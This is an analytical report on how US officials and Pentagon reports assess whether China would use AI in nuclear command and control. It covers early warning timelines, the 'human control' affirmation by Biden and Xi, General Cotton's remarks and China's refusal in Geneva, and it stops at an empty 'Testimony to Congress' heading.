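# US official views on China's stance toward AI in nuclear command and control

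## Nuclear command and control, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. Specialists call it NC3 when they include the communications links. In the early 2020s US officials began to ask whether and at what point China would let AI take part in a nuclear decision. The State Department's arms control bureau commissioned research on the wider problem from CNA, a US research organisation. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, judged it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI.

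In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is one step in a longer process, and most of the software a military might want would be used before or after it.

### From sensor to launch

This section has to use the US system as its model because the United States publishes a good deal about its own nuclear command, though China's system differs in ways outsiders can only partly see. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. These functions run continuously, in peacetime and in crisis. Following a single alarm through the system makes it easier to see where software could enter.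 The five steps are sensing, assessment of the warning, preparation of options, the employment decision (the decision to use nuclear weapons), and transmission and launch.

The whole chain has to meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. The chain also has to work fast. According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose. This time pressure is a large part of why software in the chain is appealing, but also of why it is dangerous, because a person with a few minutes can check very little. Participants in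 workshops that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on worried less about AI outputs that people have time to validate than about outputs meant to support a rapid decision.

**Sensing.** Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. Machines already do most of this work. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that the system automatically raises an alert when a signal crosses a preset threshold, and human analysts verify the output. AI could find patterns in the sensor data faster and distinguish warheads from decoys more accurately. The workshop participants thought AI had already entered parts of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

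**Assessment of the warning.** Officers in command centres then judge whether the alert is real. The US system relies on "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The officers compare the two and look for further confirmation. AI could merge the feeds more quickly and flag probable false alarms.

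The usual example given for keeping a person at this step is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that he knew the system was new and relatively untested, decided the alarm was probably false, and did not report an attack. The sensors had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov avoided a false report because he doubted the equipment itself, and software scoring the same sensor data would not necessarily have accounted for a fault in the sensors. People can also fail to question a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which he expects to be worst in a crisis.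 He is just as wary of officers who dismiss a correct machine out of gut instinct.

**Preparation of options.** If the warning appears to be real, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and the country's most senior officers, who explain the attack and the possible responses. A military aide carries a satchel that reportedly contains prepared war plans. If there is time, the President can ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear operations, for an alternative. Decision-support software at this step sorts data, assesses the situation or proposes options to a person who decides. Saltini and colleagues describe existing programs in command centres that present options and their consequences to leaders. They expect AI to also re-rank targets and strike options as new intelligence arrives, with targeting officers reviewing the changes. A short list prepared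 by software can determine much of the outcome before the President chooses.

In the United States, the President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He can take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. An AI system could in principle recommend a single course of action, or trigger a launch itself under conditions that people had set beforehand. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built so that a retaliatory order could go out even if an attack had killed the leadership.

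**Transmission and launch.** The President identifies himself with codes unique to him and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Command posts pass it on to missile silos, bombers and submarines as an encrypted emergency action message, with relay aircraft as a backup if ground stations fail. Software can already compose these messages once a person has decided, and AI could route them around damaged or jammed links faster than any operator could. People authenticate the order and carry it out, and under the two-person rule, two people must agree and act together. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a President's decision.

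It is unclear from public sources how much AI the US chain already contains. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it highly likely that integration was under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak support because using AI in laboratory research is different from using it in a command post. Their stronger evidence is that General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, called AI "central" to NC3 modernisation. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI and what counts as part of NC3. Outsiders know far less about China on either point.

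### Two positions that sound alike

A rule of "no AI in nuclear command" would keep AI out of all five steps, while "no AI making the employment decision" applies only to the fourth, so a government could follow it and still use AI in the other four. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on the US policy, insists on this distinction in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. He calls the broader rule "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning and detection, and he wants to protect the employment decision instead.

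Shanahan agrees that the decision must stay human but does not think this solves much of the problem. AI in the earlier steps, or in ordinary intelligence systems that feed them, can give leaders false confidence in the information they see, and they may not know that AI helped produce it. McGuire's position has a practical advantage because two rival governments can state it in one sentence. Shanahan's concern is harder to address because a rule about the fourth step would not cover AI used elsewhere.

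The terms US officials use do not exactly match either position. "Human in the loop" means that a person must take part in a process before it can act. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the first three steps and "executing" covers the fifth, so the pledge applies to more than the decision itself. It does not exclude AI from any step, but it requires a person to take part. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reported that Air Force and Space Force officers have used a looser formula, that people will be in "or at least on" the loop. A person on the loop supervises and can step in, but the process can go ahead without them.

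The November 2024 affirmation uses the phrase "human control" for the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not define it. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), found that all five accept the idea of humans in the loop, but it was unclear how far they agree on what that means.

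### The Chinese side

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The PLA Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham describes supporting those missiles as the main role of China's NC3. She also describes automation of parts of the system, which need not involve AI.

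China has declared a no-first-use policy, under which it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A state that keeps to this policy needs its command chain only to respond to an attack. If it waits for warheads to land before responding, a false alarm is very unlikely to trigger a launch. Launch on warning, a counterstrike after detection but before impact, removes that protection and depends far more on sensing and assessment. The Pentagon believes China is working towards something similar, which it calls an early warning counterstrike, with alerts that reach a command centre within minutes.

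China publishes very little about how its nuclear command works. Beijing responds to questions about the secrecy around its growing arsenal by repeating its no-first-use policy, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the US Air Force's China institute, says the Rocket Force deliberately mixes its nuclear and conventional weapons and their command networks (The Washington Times, 2026). If he is right, AI that the PLA adopts for conventional missiles could end up close to nuclear command systems without anyone deciding to put it there.

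### How to read the US sources

The fullest US source is the annual report on China's military that Congress requires from the Pentagon, usually called the China Military Power Report. It gives the department's considered view, but because it is unclassified, it mostly presents conclusions without the intelligence behind them. The 2025 edition mainly covers 2024. Its preface sets out the Trump administration's policy towards Beijing, so it is best read separately from the analysis that follows.

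Commanders give prepared testimony to Congress and speak more freely at conferences. They are most authoritative about their own forces, as when Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". When they discuss China, they are relaying an assessment. Former officials can explain how a policy came about, but they no longer speak for the government.

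A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting, and the other side need not have agreed to it. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into two readouts counts as a win in US–China arms control, but he would not call it an agreement. Shanahan calls the November 2024 affirmation an agreement, though he adds that the consensus is nonbinding.

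Intelligence-based reports also use words to express probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" and "probably" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99. The Pentagon wrote in its 2025 report that China "probably" made progress in 2024 on its early warning counterstrike. On ODNI's scale, that leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that it did not. In the same report, the Pentagon wrote with much more confidence that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargaming, a much less alarming use.

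Probability is separate from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. An analyst can say "probably" on very thin evidence. The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the classic essay on the subject, allows the word for a judgement based on little more than the logic of the situation.

ODNI's percentages are only a rough guide to Pentagon reports. Its directive governs the intelligence agencies and does not mention the Pentagon's report to Congress. The directive also discourages analysts from mixing "likely" and "probably", which belong to separate sets of terms, but the Pentagon's 2025 report uses both throughout. Even within the agencies, use of the official scale may be limited. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had worked on used it. It is safer to read "probably" in these documents as "more likely than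 not" than to assign it a percentage.

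## How the Pentagon describes China's early warning and counterstrike system

The Pentagon gave its current view of China's early warning counterstrike in about a page of its December 2025 report. It cites satellites, radars, some test launches and a count of loaded silos as evidence. The passage does not mention AI, but it includes timings from which one can estimate how quickly China's leaders would have to decide.

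### From satellite to silo

An alert would begin with infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they can watch the same part of the Earth continuously. They belong to a series called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan ("communications technology test"). The Pentagon believes China probably strengthened its warning network by launching two more in 2024 and early 2025, both likely with infrared sensors.

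These satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. "Reportedly" is weaker than the "probably" that the Pentagon uses elsewhere on the page, and it suggests that the department is repeating figures from a source it does not name.

China also has several large ground-based phased-array radars, which can detect a ballistic missile thousands of kilometres away. The Pentagon judges that they "probably can corroborate" an alert from the satellites and add data of their own. China therefore has the equipment for a second check, but that does not mean it has a rule requiring one. The United States has such a rule, known as dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China likely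 has no such rule, though they concede that no outsider can say so with high confidence.

The information then goes to "a command authority", which could order a counterstrike before impact. The Pentagon does not say who that is. In 2019 Cunningham wrote that the first priority of China's arrangements was strict control by the top leaders over both raising the alert level of nuclear weapons and using them. She also described an automated network that lets those leaders skip levels in the chain of command. The order would therefore probably have to come from them.

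*Nuclear Challenges* (2024), an unclassified overview by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, put China's new silos for solid-fuel missiles at about 300. The Department of War says that the PLA has likely loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31-class ICBMs, and that these missiles are "very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike. Solid-fuel missiles suit this purpose because crews do not have to fuel them before launch.

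The Pentagon's statement about loaded silos covers only missiles, which may not have nuclear warheads fitted. *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (El Cronista, 2026) reports an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that China has only about 34 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, with the rest in storage. Both claims could be true, in which case most of the loaded silos could not take part in a nuclear counterstrike at a few minutes' notice unless China had already fitted the warheads during a crisis. SIPRI cannot see inside the silos, so its number is uncertain, but that number matters more for the speed of a Chinese response than the size of the whole stockpile, which the Pentagon puts in the low 600s and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 600.

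In December 2024 the PLA fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre into western China. The Pentagon inferred that China can rapidly launch multiple missiles from silos, as an early warning counterstrike would require. This inference seems reasonable, but it covers only the launch, which is the final step of a counterstrike. The Pentagon does not claim that an alert from the satellites or radars set off the launches, and crews at a training centre presumably knew about them in advance. The same Pentagon report also links corruption in procurement to faulty equipment, including malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A stuck lid could prevent a missile from launching within the few minutes available for a counterstrike.

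### How much time is left to decide

The Pentagon gives no flight time for an ICBM. The Congressional Research Service says a missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. This is a fair substitute because US missile fields are roughly 10,000 kilometres from China's silo fields. The results below are calculations from these figures, not Pentagon estimates.

The Pentagon's wording doesn't make clear whether the three to four minutes run from launch or from detection. If they run from launch, the alert arrives with 26 to 27 minutes of flight left. If they run from detection, the 90 seconds for detection come first, so the alert arrives 4.5 to 5.5 minutes after launch, with 24.5 to 25.5 minutes left. The Pentagon gives all of these times as upper limits, so the alert could arrive sooner.

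Waiting for the radars to detect the missile takes far more time. A missile that covers 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes travels about 333 kilometres a minute on average. The Pentagon gives the radars' range only as "thousands of kilometers", so the table includes two possible distances. The calculations assume a constant speed and a radar close to the target. A radar nearer the missile's path would detect it earlier.

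| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes left of a 30-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert, counted from launch | 3 to 4 | 26 to 27 |
| Satellite alert, counted from detection | 4.5 to 5.5 | 24.5 to 25.5 |
| Radar contact at 4,000 km | 18 | 12 |
| Radar contact at 2,000 km | 24 | 6 |

On these assumptions, leaders who act on the satellites alone have about 25 minutes, while those who wait for a second sensor have six to twelve. If they wait, it doesn't matter which reading of the alert figure is right, because the radar contact comes much later under either.

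China's leaders would have less than the full six to twelve minutes to decide, because officers must first assess the data and reach them, and the order must then travel to the silos in time for the missiles to get away before the warheads arrive. The Pentagon gives no figure for how long these steps take. If they took three minutes in total, a figure chosen only for illustration, the leaders would have three to nine minutes to decide. This is close to some analysts' estimate that a US President facing the same 30-minute flight would have less than ten minutes.

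A missile launched from a US submarine near China could shorten the time further. If it needed half the flight time of an ICBM and satellites detected it as quickly, China would have 11 to 12 minutes after the alert on one reading and 9.5 to 10.5 on the other, including any time spent checking radar.

### How the judgement changed between 2019 and 2026

When Cunningham wrote in 2019, China's early warning consisted only of ground-based radars on its own territory. The Pentagon's 2020 and 2021 reports said recent developments suggested that China intended to move to launch on warning with a larger silo-based force. By October 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency had gone further, writing that the PLA "is implementing" such a posture and probably wants to keep at least part of its force in it, especially the new silo units. The agency also reported that since 2017 the Rocket Force had held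 exercises that combined warning of a nuclear strike with launch-on-warning responses. Those exercises are better evidence of a working system than the December 2024 launches because they included both the warning and the response.

The December 2025 report contains more hardware but makes a more cautious overall claim. The Pentagon says only that China has probably made progress in its "attempts to achieve" the capability, which, read literally, falls short of implementing it. It expects refinement and training to continue for the rest of the decade. This wording does not show that the Pentagon has retreated from its earlier assessments, because it shortened the report to concentrate on new information and stopped repeating older assessments, as Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The firmest conclusion is that the Pentagon now has more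 evidence for the separate parts, but its 2025 report does not claim that they already work together reliably.

The December 2025 report was still the latest edition in mid-November 2026, according to El Cronista. The Associated Press was still using the report's warhead figure on 20 November (Tang 2026, *China’s nuclear buildup is ‘hot and heavy,’ Trump says*). More recent official numbers come from the 2026 statement to Congress by James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, citing The Washington Times, gives them in *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань* as more than 600 warheads and about 400 ICBMs, with up to 700 ICBMs possible by 2035. Adams also told Congress that the readiness of China's nuclear forces was rising. This fits the Pentagon's account of the counterstrike, although forces can become readier without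 moving to launch on warning.

The idea of an early warning counterstrike predates the hardware for it. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Chinese leaders dropped several plans for nuclear modernisation in the 1980s because the country lacked the technology and the world looked safer. The agency says the PLA later revived some of these concepts, including the early warning counterstrike. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, also finds continuity. Drawing on Chinese sources, he argues that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is, whereas many in Washington see a break with China's old policy of minimal deterrence. On either account, China wanted to launch on warning for reasons unrelated to AI.

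### "Multiple manned C2 organs"

The Defense Intelligence Agency's overview also contains a rare US statement about the people in this chain. "PLA writings suggest multiple manned C2 organs are involved in this process", the agency wrote, and it called the posture broadly similar to those of the United States and Russia. C2 stands for command and control, and an organ here is a headquarters or staff body. The agency published the overview on 23 October 2024. *DIA Releases Nuclear Challenges Intelligence Overview* (2024), its announcement, credits the work to the agency's Defense Counterproliferation Office. The overview uses information only up to 15 August, so it could not have drawn on the November exchange in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control.

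The sentence counts against the idea that China is building a system that launches automatically, because several groups of people can question an alert that passes through several staffed bodies. But it is cautiously worded ("suggest") and based on PLA writings, which may describe how officers want the system to work rather than how it does. "Manned" also means only that people are present, so it could describe an officer who studies raw radar tracks or one who has thirty seconds to approve a conclusion that software has already reached. The comparison with the United States does not settle this, because US sensors also raise alerts automatically before a person looks at them.

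### No first use

An early warning counterstrike is consistent, in theory, with China's declared policy of no first use, because a Chinese launch before impact is still a response if the adversary has already fired. However, a launch on a false alarm would be first use, even if China's leaders believed they were under attack.

US defense officials view China's no-first-use policy with some suspicion. The Department of War notes that China is also trying to use its nuclear forces to deter non-nuclear military action. The Defense Intelligence Agency says China's strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike after a conventional attack that threatens its nuclear forces or their command. Yet the agency also says no first use is consistent with the PLA's wish to keep retaliation carefully controlled and avoid a long series of nuclear exchanges.

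Beijing's public position on launch on warning is hard to reconcile with the system the Pentagon describes. China's foreign ministry has called on all nuclear-weapon states to abandon launch-on-warning strategies, and the Defense Intelligence Agency lists that appeal under the heading "China's Inconsistent Message and Action". Some Chinese experts seem uneasy about the change in China's posture. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. He presented this as a criticism of Biden's nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom read it as an indirect criticism of China's own posture.

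### Why a short warning might favour automation

One argument is that launch on warning gives a state a reason to automate. The state must launch its counterstrike before the incoming missiles hit, and every check on the warning uses up some of that time. It can save time by using faster software for the steps before the launch decision, but if the time left still seems too short, it may be tempted to automate the decision as well.

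This is an inference about incentives. Neither the Pentagon's page on the counterstrike nor the Defense Intelligence Agency's passage reports that China plans to automate a launch decision.

Chinese technical writing gives some support to the first half of the argument. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese texts on AI, which found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, an emphasis US military analysts did not share. Richter and Tom also found that a research director in the Rocket Force had won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Researchers linked to the PLA have tried to use machine learning to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment, and some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones. The combined assessment would be faster and less affected by one faulty sensor. But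 an officer who sees only that assessment cannot tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile, which is what dual phenomenology is meant to show.

Richter and Tom conclude that China prefers technical fixes for false alarms to political or procedural ones that would slow it down. They base this partly on how few political or procedural proposals appear in Chinese journals. This is weak evidence, because a military is very unlikely to discuss its rules for authorising a nuclear launch in a journal. Their material describes research, so it doesn't establish what the Rocket Force has installed.

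Fear of American AI may add to the pressure. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) summarises a 23 November 2026 New York Times investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In one, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences write that AI and other technologies could cut the US nuclear decision process to 90 seconds or less, from the usual 15 to 30 minutes. An officer who believes this has a motive to speed up China's decision process too. However, the claim is a forecast about the United States, and La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation includes no official statement from Beijing.

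The second half of the argument, that faster warning leads to an automated decision, is much weaker. Software that assesses an alert faster can give the person deciding more time, and some of the Chinese analysts Richter and Tom cite want AI in early warning partly for that reason. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China would keep an automated retaliation system alongside its early warning counterstrike. They point to an expert who warned against such systems in 2021 in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, citing false alarms in 1980 and 1983.

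China also has other ways to avoid having to decide within minutes. The Defense Intelligence Agency counts six Chinese missile submarines, enough for continuous patrols in peacetime, and describes a growing force of missiles on road-mobile launchers. If leaders trust that enough of these would survive a first strike, they can wait, and the few minutes in the table matter less. The fear that American AI could find mobile missiles makes waiting look riskier. But automating launch would also require a leadership that puts strict control over its own weapons first, as Cunningham describes, to accept a machine that could start a nuclear war without its approval.

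## What US reports and officials concluded about Chinese intentions

US officials have said far less about AI in Chinese nuclear command than about China's missiles or its military AI in general. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the Pentagon's China Military Power Report discuss both AI and nuclear forces but do not connect the two. Officials who spoke about using AI in nuclear command in 2024 expressed a hope, described a Chinese refusal to accept limits, or admitted that they did not know.

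These statements are easy to misread because they are different kinds of claims. US analysts may report what the PLA already has (an observed capability) or what it says it wants (a stated aspiration). They may also infer its plans from indirect evidence (an inferred intention), or say that they cannot tell (professed ignorance). For example, if a general says he doesn't know whether China has a rule against automated launch, a careless summary can report that China plans to automate launch.

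### AI in the 2024 report

The 2024 edition of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* covers events through early 2024, months before Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In it, the Pentagon explains that what the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare" means bringing AI, along with tools such as big data and quantum computing, into "every level of warfare".

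The most specific passage is about C4ISR, the military's abbreviation for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The Pentagon names three areas in which the PLA wants AI in its future systems:

- processing reconnaissance data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals
- recognising targets automatically in that data
- supporting commanders' decisions.

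In the nuclear chain, the first two would belong to sensing and assessment, and the third to preparing options. None of them is the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "including" before the list means the PLA may want AI elsewhere too, but the Pentagon does not say where.

The passage concerns the armed forces generally. The Pentagon is describing networks that carry intelligence, logistics data and weather reports to field commanders, so that the army, navy, air force and missile units can fight together. Many of those commanders work for China's five regional theatre commands, which the Pentagon says have operational authority over conventional forces. An AI tool built for a theatre commander would therefore not necessarily be part of the system that controls nuclear weapons.

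The passage is also mostly about the future. The Pentagon reports that the PLA has adopted software that combines many kinds of data into a real-time picture for its forces, but the Pentagon calls this "big data analytics" and treats it as a first step. It says China's shrinking access to Western technology may hold back the move to a fully "intelligentized" military, although China is trying to make the critical technologies itself.

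### The nuclear chapter

The ten or so pages of the same edition's nuclear chapter do not mention AI, even in the passage on launch on warning, the obvious place for it. The Department of Defense writes in that passage that PLA writings suggest "multiple manned C2 organs" take part. The Defense Intelligence Agency had published the identical sentence in its October 2024 overview, so the two documents should count as one piece of evidence.

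The Pentagon reports that PLA writings recognise that command and control systems, including early warning systems, can cause accidental nuclear war. Chinese officers may have learned this partly from experience. In the 1970s and 1980s China considered using a radar to support launch on warning for its silo-based missiles, but the warning system was apparently unreliable.

The chapter's omission of AI does not prove that there is nothing to report. Congress requires both classified and unclassified versions of the report, so the Pentagon could have put a finding in the classified one. Software is also harder to observe than hardware, since a satellite can photograph a silo but not the program running in a command post.

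The public version of the Pentagon's report does cover nuclear matters in detail, including reactor fuel shipments from Russia, tritium production and the duty rosters that keep some missile battalions ready to launch. The Pentagon also acknowledges that how China's leaders would respond to conventional attacks on their nuclear forces "remains a key unknown", and that China's long-term nuclear requirements are unclear from public sources. It acknowledges no such uncertainty about AI in nuclear command, which suggests that its analysts did not treat the subject as one of the main open questions about the Chinese force, at least in public.

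### The 2025 report

The Department of War wrote more about AI in the 2025 edition but still did not link it to nuclear command. The nuclear section comes close to the subject only in its comments on arms control, where the department credits China with affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention AI.

The main statements about AI in the two editions all concern the PLA or China's defence industry in general.

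| What the Pentagon wrote | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA has adopted big data analytics that combine data into a real-time picture | Department of Defense (2024 edition) | Observed capability |
| The PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit | Department of War (2025 edition) | Observed capability |
| Unmanned systems advertised with AI generally still need people to set targets, steer them or give extensive input | Department of War (2025 edition) | Observed capability, and its limits |
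| The PLA hopes to use AI for reconnaissance data, target recognition and decision support | Department of Defense (2024 edition) | Stated aspiration |
| The PLA's main concept for fighting the United States would use AI to process information and speed up decisions | Department of War (2025 edition) | Stated aspiration |
| Future PLA information systems will "likely" use AI | Department of Defense (2024 edition) | Inferred intention |
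| The PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargaming | Department of War (2025 edition) | Inferred intention |

The observed capabilities, big data analytics and automated tracking, are the least dramatic of those listed. They may or may not involve what most people would call AI, and the Pentagon does not use the term for either. It was sceptical of what Chinese companies advertised at the November 2024 air show in Zhuhai, where the AI features on display were either claims about the future or modest tools for narrow uses. These findings describe 2024, and AI has advanced quickly since.

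The fighting concept in the table is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which PLA writers began to discuss in 2021. It would link sensors and forces in every domain under one command and use them to find and attack weak points in the US military system. The Department of War says a primary aspect of the concept is using AI and big data for "swift and informed operational decision-making". Speed matters for the same reason as in nuclear warning, but the concept's purpose is to win a conventional war against US forces.

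Wargaming could be relevant to nuclear planning. The PLA envisions staff officers running a simulation that shows the results of different courses of action, and the commander adjusting the plan. The Pentagon does not say that the PLA does this with nuclear plans, but if it did, AI would influence which options reached the leadership.

The Pentagon also says that Chinese large language models have narrowed the gap with the leading US ones, and that such models could answer questions for military decision-makers. It reports that throughout 2024 China invested in AI for "decision-making assistance", along with drones, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and information campaigns. This investment is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show which commanders would get the resulting systems. The Pentagon adds that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

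### Could general military AI reach the nuclear chain?

The Pentagon arguably did not need to mention nuclear command separately. If the PLA wants AI at every level of warfare, that presumably includes nuclear war, and some facts in the two reports support this reading.

The best evidence that China may use AI for missile warning is how the PLA is organised. According to the Department of War, the PLA's Aerospace Force supports most of China's national satellites and also works on missile early warning, with access to the large radars that track ballistic missiles. If this force adopts AI to process reconnaissance data, it would have the skills and motive to use similar software on warning data. The Pentagon also expects China's planned low-orbit satellite constellations to serve several purposes, probably including communications, early warning and targeting.

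Missile units are a second route if, as Mulvaney says, the Rocket Force mixes its nuclear and conventional command networks. The Department of Defense gives this claim some support by warning that an attack on conventional missile command centres could accidentally damage nuclear command and control. This implies that the two systems share locations, equipment or links.

Both routes affect the early steps of the chain or the equipment around it, and neither gives software the authority to launch. To grant that authority, the leadership would have to give up some of the strict control over nuclear use that Cunningham describes. PLA texts on "war control" make this look even less likely, because they call for controlling the pace, scope and scale of a conflict from peacetime through war.

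Xi's distrust of his own officers could make him either more or less willing to rely on AI. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, complained about false reports to the commission's leaders. A year later he was reportedly in detention, according to the Department of War. A leader who cannot trust what his generals tell him might prefer data straight from the sensors. But he might also distrust software that those generals bought from a defence industry with many corruption cases. The department draws neither conclusion, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

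This evidence makes it reasonable to expect AI in Chinese early warning. Richter and Tom also describe Chinese research on combining sensor data, which makes this use more likely. These chapters give no basis for expecting AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What General Cotton said

General Cotton made the best-known official remark on the subject to reporters on 13 August 2024, at his command's annual deterrence conference. The Washington Times (2024) opened its story by reporting that US strategic forces prohibit the use of AI to authorise nuclear weapons operations "even though nuclear-armed adversaries China and Russia may not".

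The words "may not" are the newspaper's. In the passage it quotes, Cotton was talking about WOPR, the computer that controls the US nuclear arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He said visitors to STRATCOM would not find one there. He argued that nobody should want such a machine to decide on the use of weapons "without having humans in the loop", because people would not understand the dynamics of its decision. He said of China and Russia, "I would hope that they understand that as well".

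Cotton expressed a hope, not an assessment. He cited no intelligence, gave no probability and described no Chinese system or plan. People don't usually express a hope about something they already know, so the remark suggests that he did not know what Beijing thought. The Washington Times also reports him as saying that whether Beijing and Moscow understood the point was another question, which fits this reading. As head of STRATCOM, he would have seen classified intelligence and could have been vague on purpose, but nobody outside the government can tell whether he was, and his words alone don't support treating the remark as a coded warning.

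Even the newspaper's version, "China may not prohibit this," is weaker evidence of China's intentions than it looks. A state can lack a rule against something it doesn't want to do. China's Central Military Commission could also have a strict but secret ban on automated launch, and outsiders would see exactly what they see now.

Cotton's standard was stricter in one respect than the later affirmation by Biden and Xi, because he wanted humans in the loop for conventional weapons as well. But he was enthusiastic about AI that helps people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. If China's military used AI to sort warning data and left the decision to the leadership, it would be following Cotton's advice.

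### The refusal in Geneva

Two months before Cotton spoke, Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at Biden's National Security Council, said in a think tank talk that China had rejected the US position on AI and nuclear launch decisions, according to The Washington Times. The rejection came at a May 2024 meeting between US and Chinese officials in Geneva.

This is better evidence than Cotton's remark because it concerns something that China did. What it reveals about Chinese plans depends on what exactly China refused, and the newspaper describes this in three ways:

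- a policy of restricting AI in decisions about the use of nuclear arms
- a position that autonomous systems should not be "near" any decision to launch a nuclear weapon
- limits on the use of AI for China's nuclear forces.

The third is much broader than the first, since it could cover early warning, maintenance or logistics. The second depends on what counts as too near. A government that wanted AI in its radars but not in its launch decisions could accept the first and refuse the other two. In the newspaper's direct quotations, Chhabra said only that all countries should sign up to the US position and that this would make sense.

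China's stated reason, which was unrelated to automation, was that even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine nuclear deterrence. Countries with smaller arsenals often make this argument, because they have more to lose if an adversary learns how their command systems work. It may also have been an excuse. Chinese officials used the occasion to protest US restrictions on the advanced chips that China's AI industry needs, so they may have seen little reason to give Washington something it wanted.

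The Washington Times reports that the refusal raised concerns that Beijing might be considering an automated system, similar to Russia's Perimeter, to fire its missiles if a first strike killed the leadership. It doesn't say who held these concerns. They are an inference from the refusal, which could have had several other causes. Xi's agreement to the human-control language that November further weakens the inference, because a leader determined to keep the option of automated launch would have had no obvious reason to change his mind within six months. However, he could have agreed to the language without meaning it.

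Unnamed US officials said in the article that it was not clear how the PLA Rocket Force would use AI in a crisis. This statement gets little attention, but it addresses Chinese intentions more directly than any other US statement here. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later went further, saying that neither side was about to hand over control, but he was speaking only about the near future and did not describe how AI might be used without handing over control.

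### Testimony to Congress

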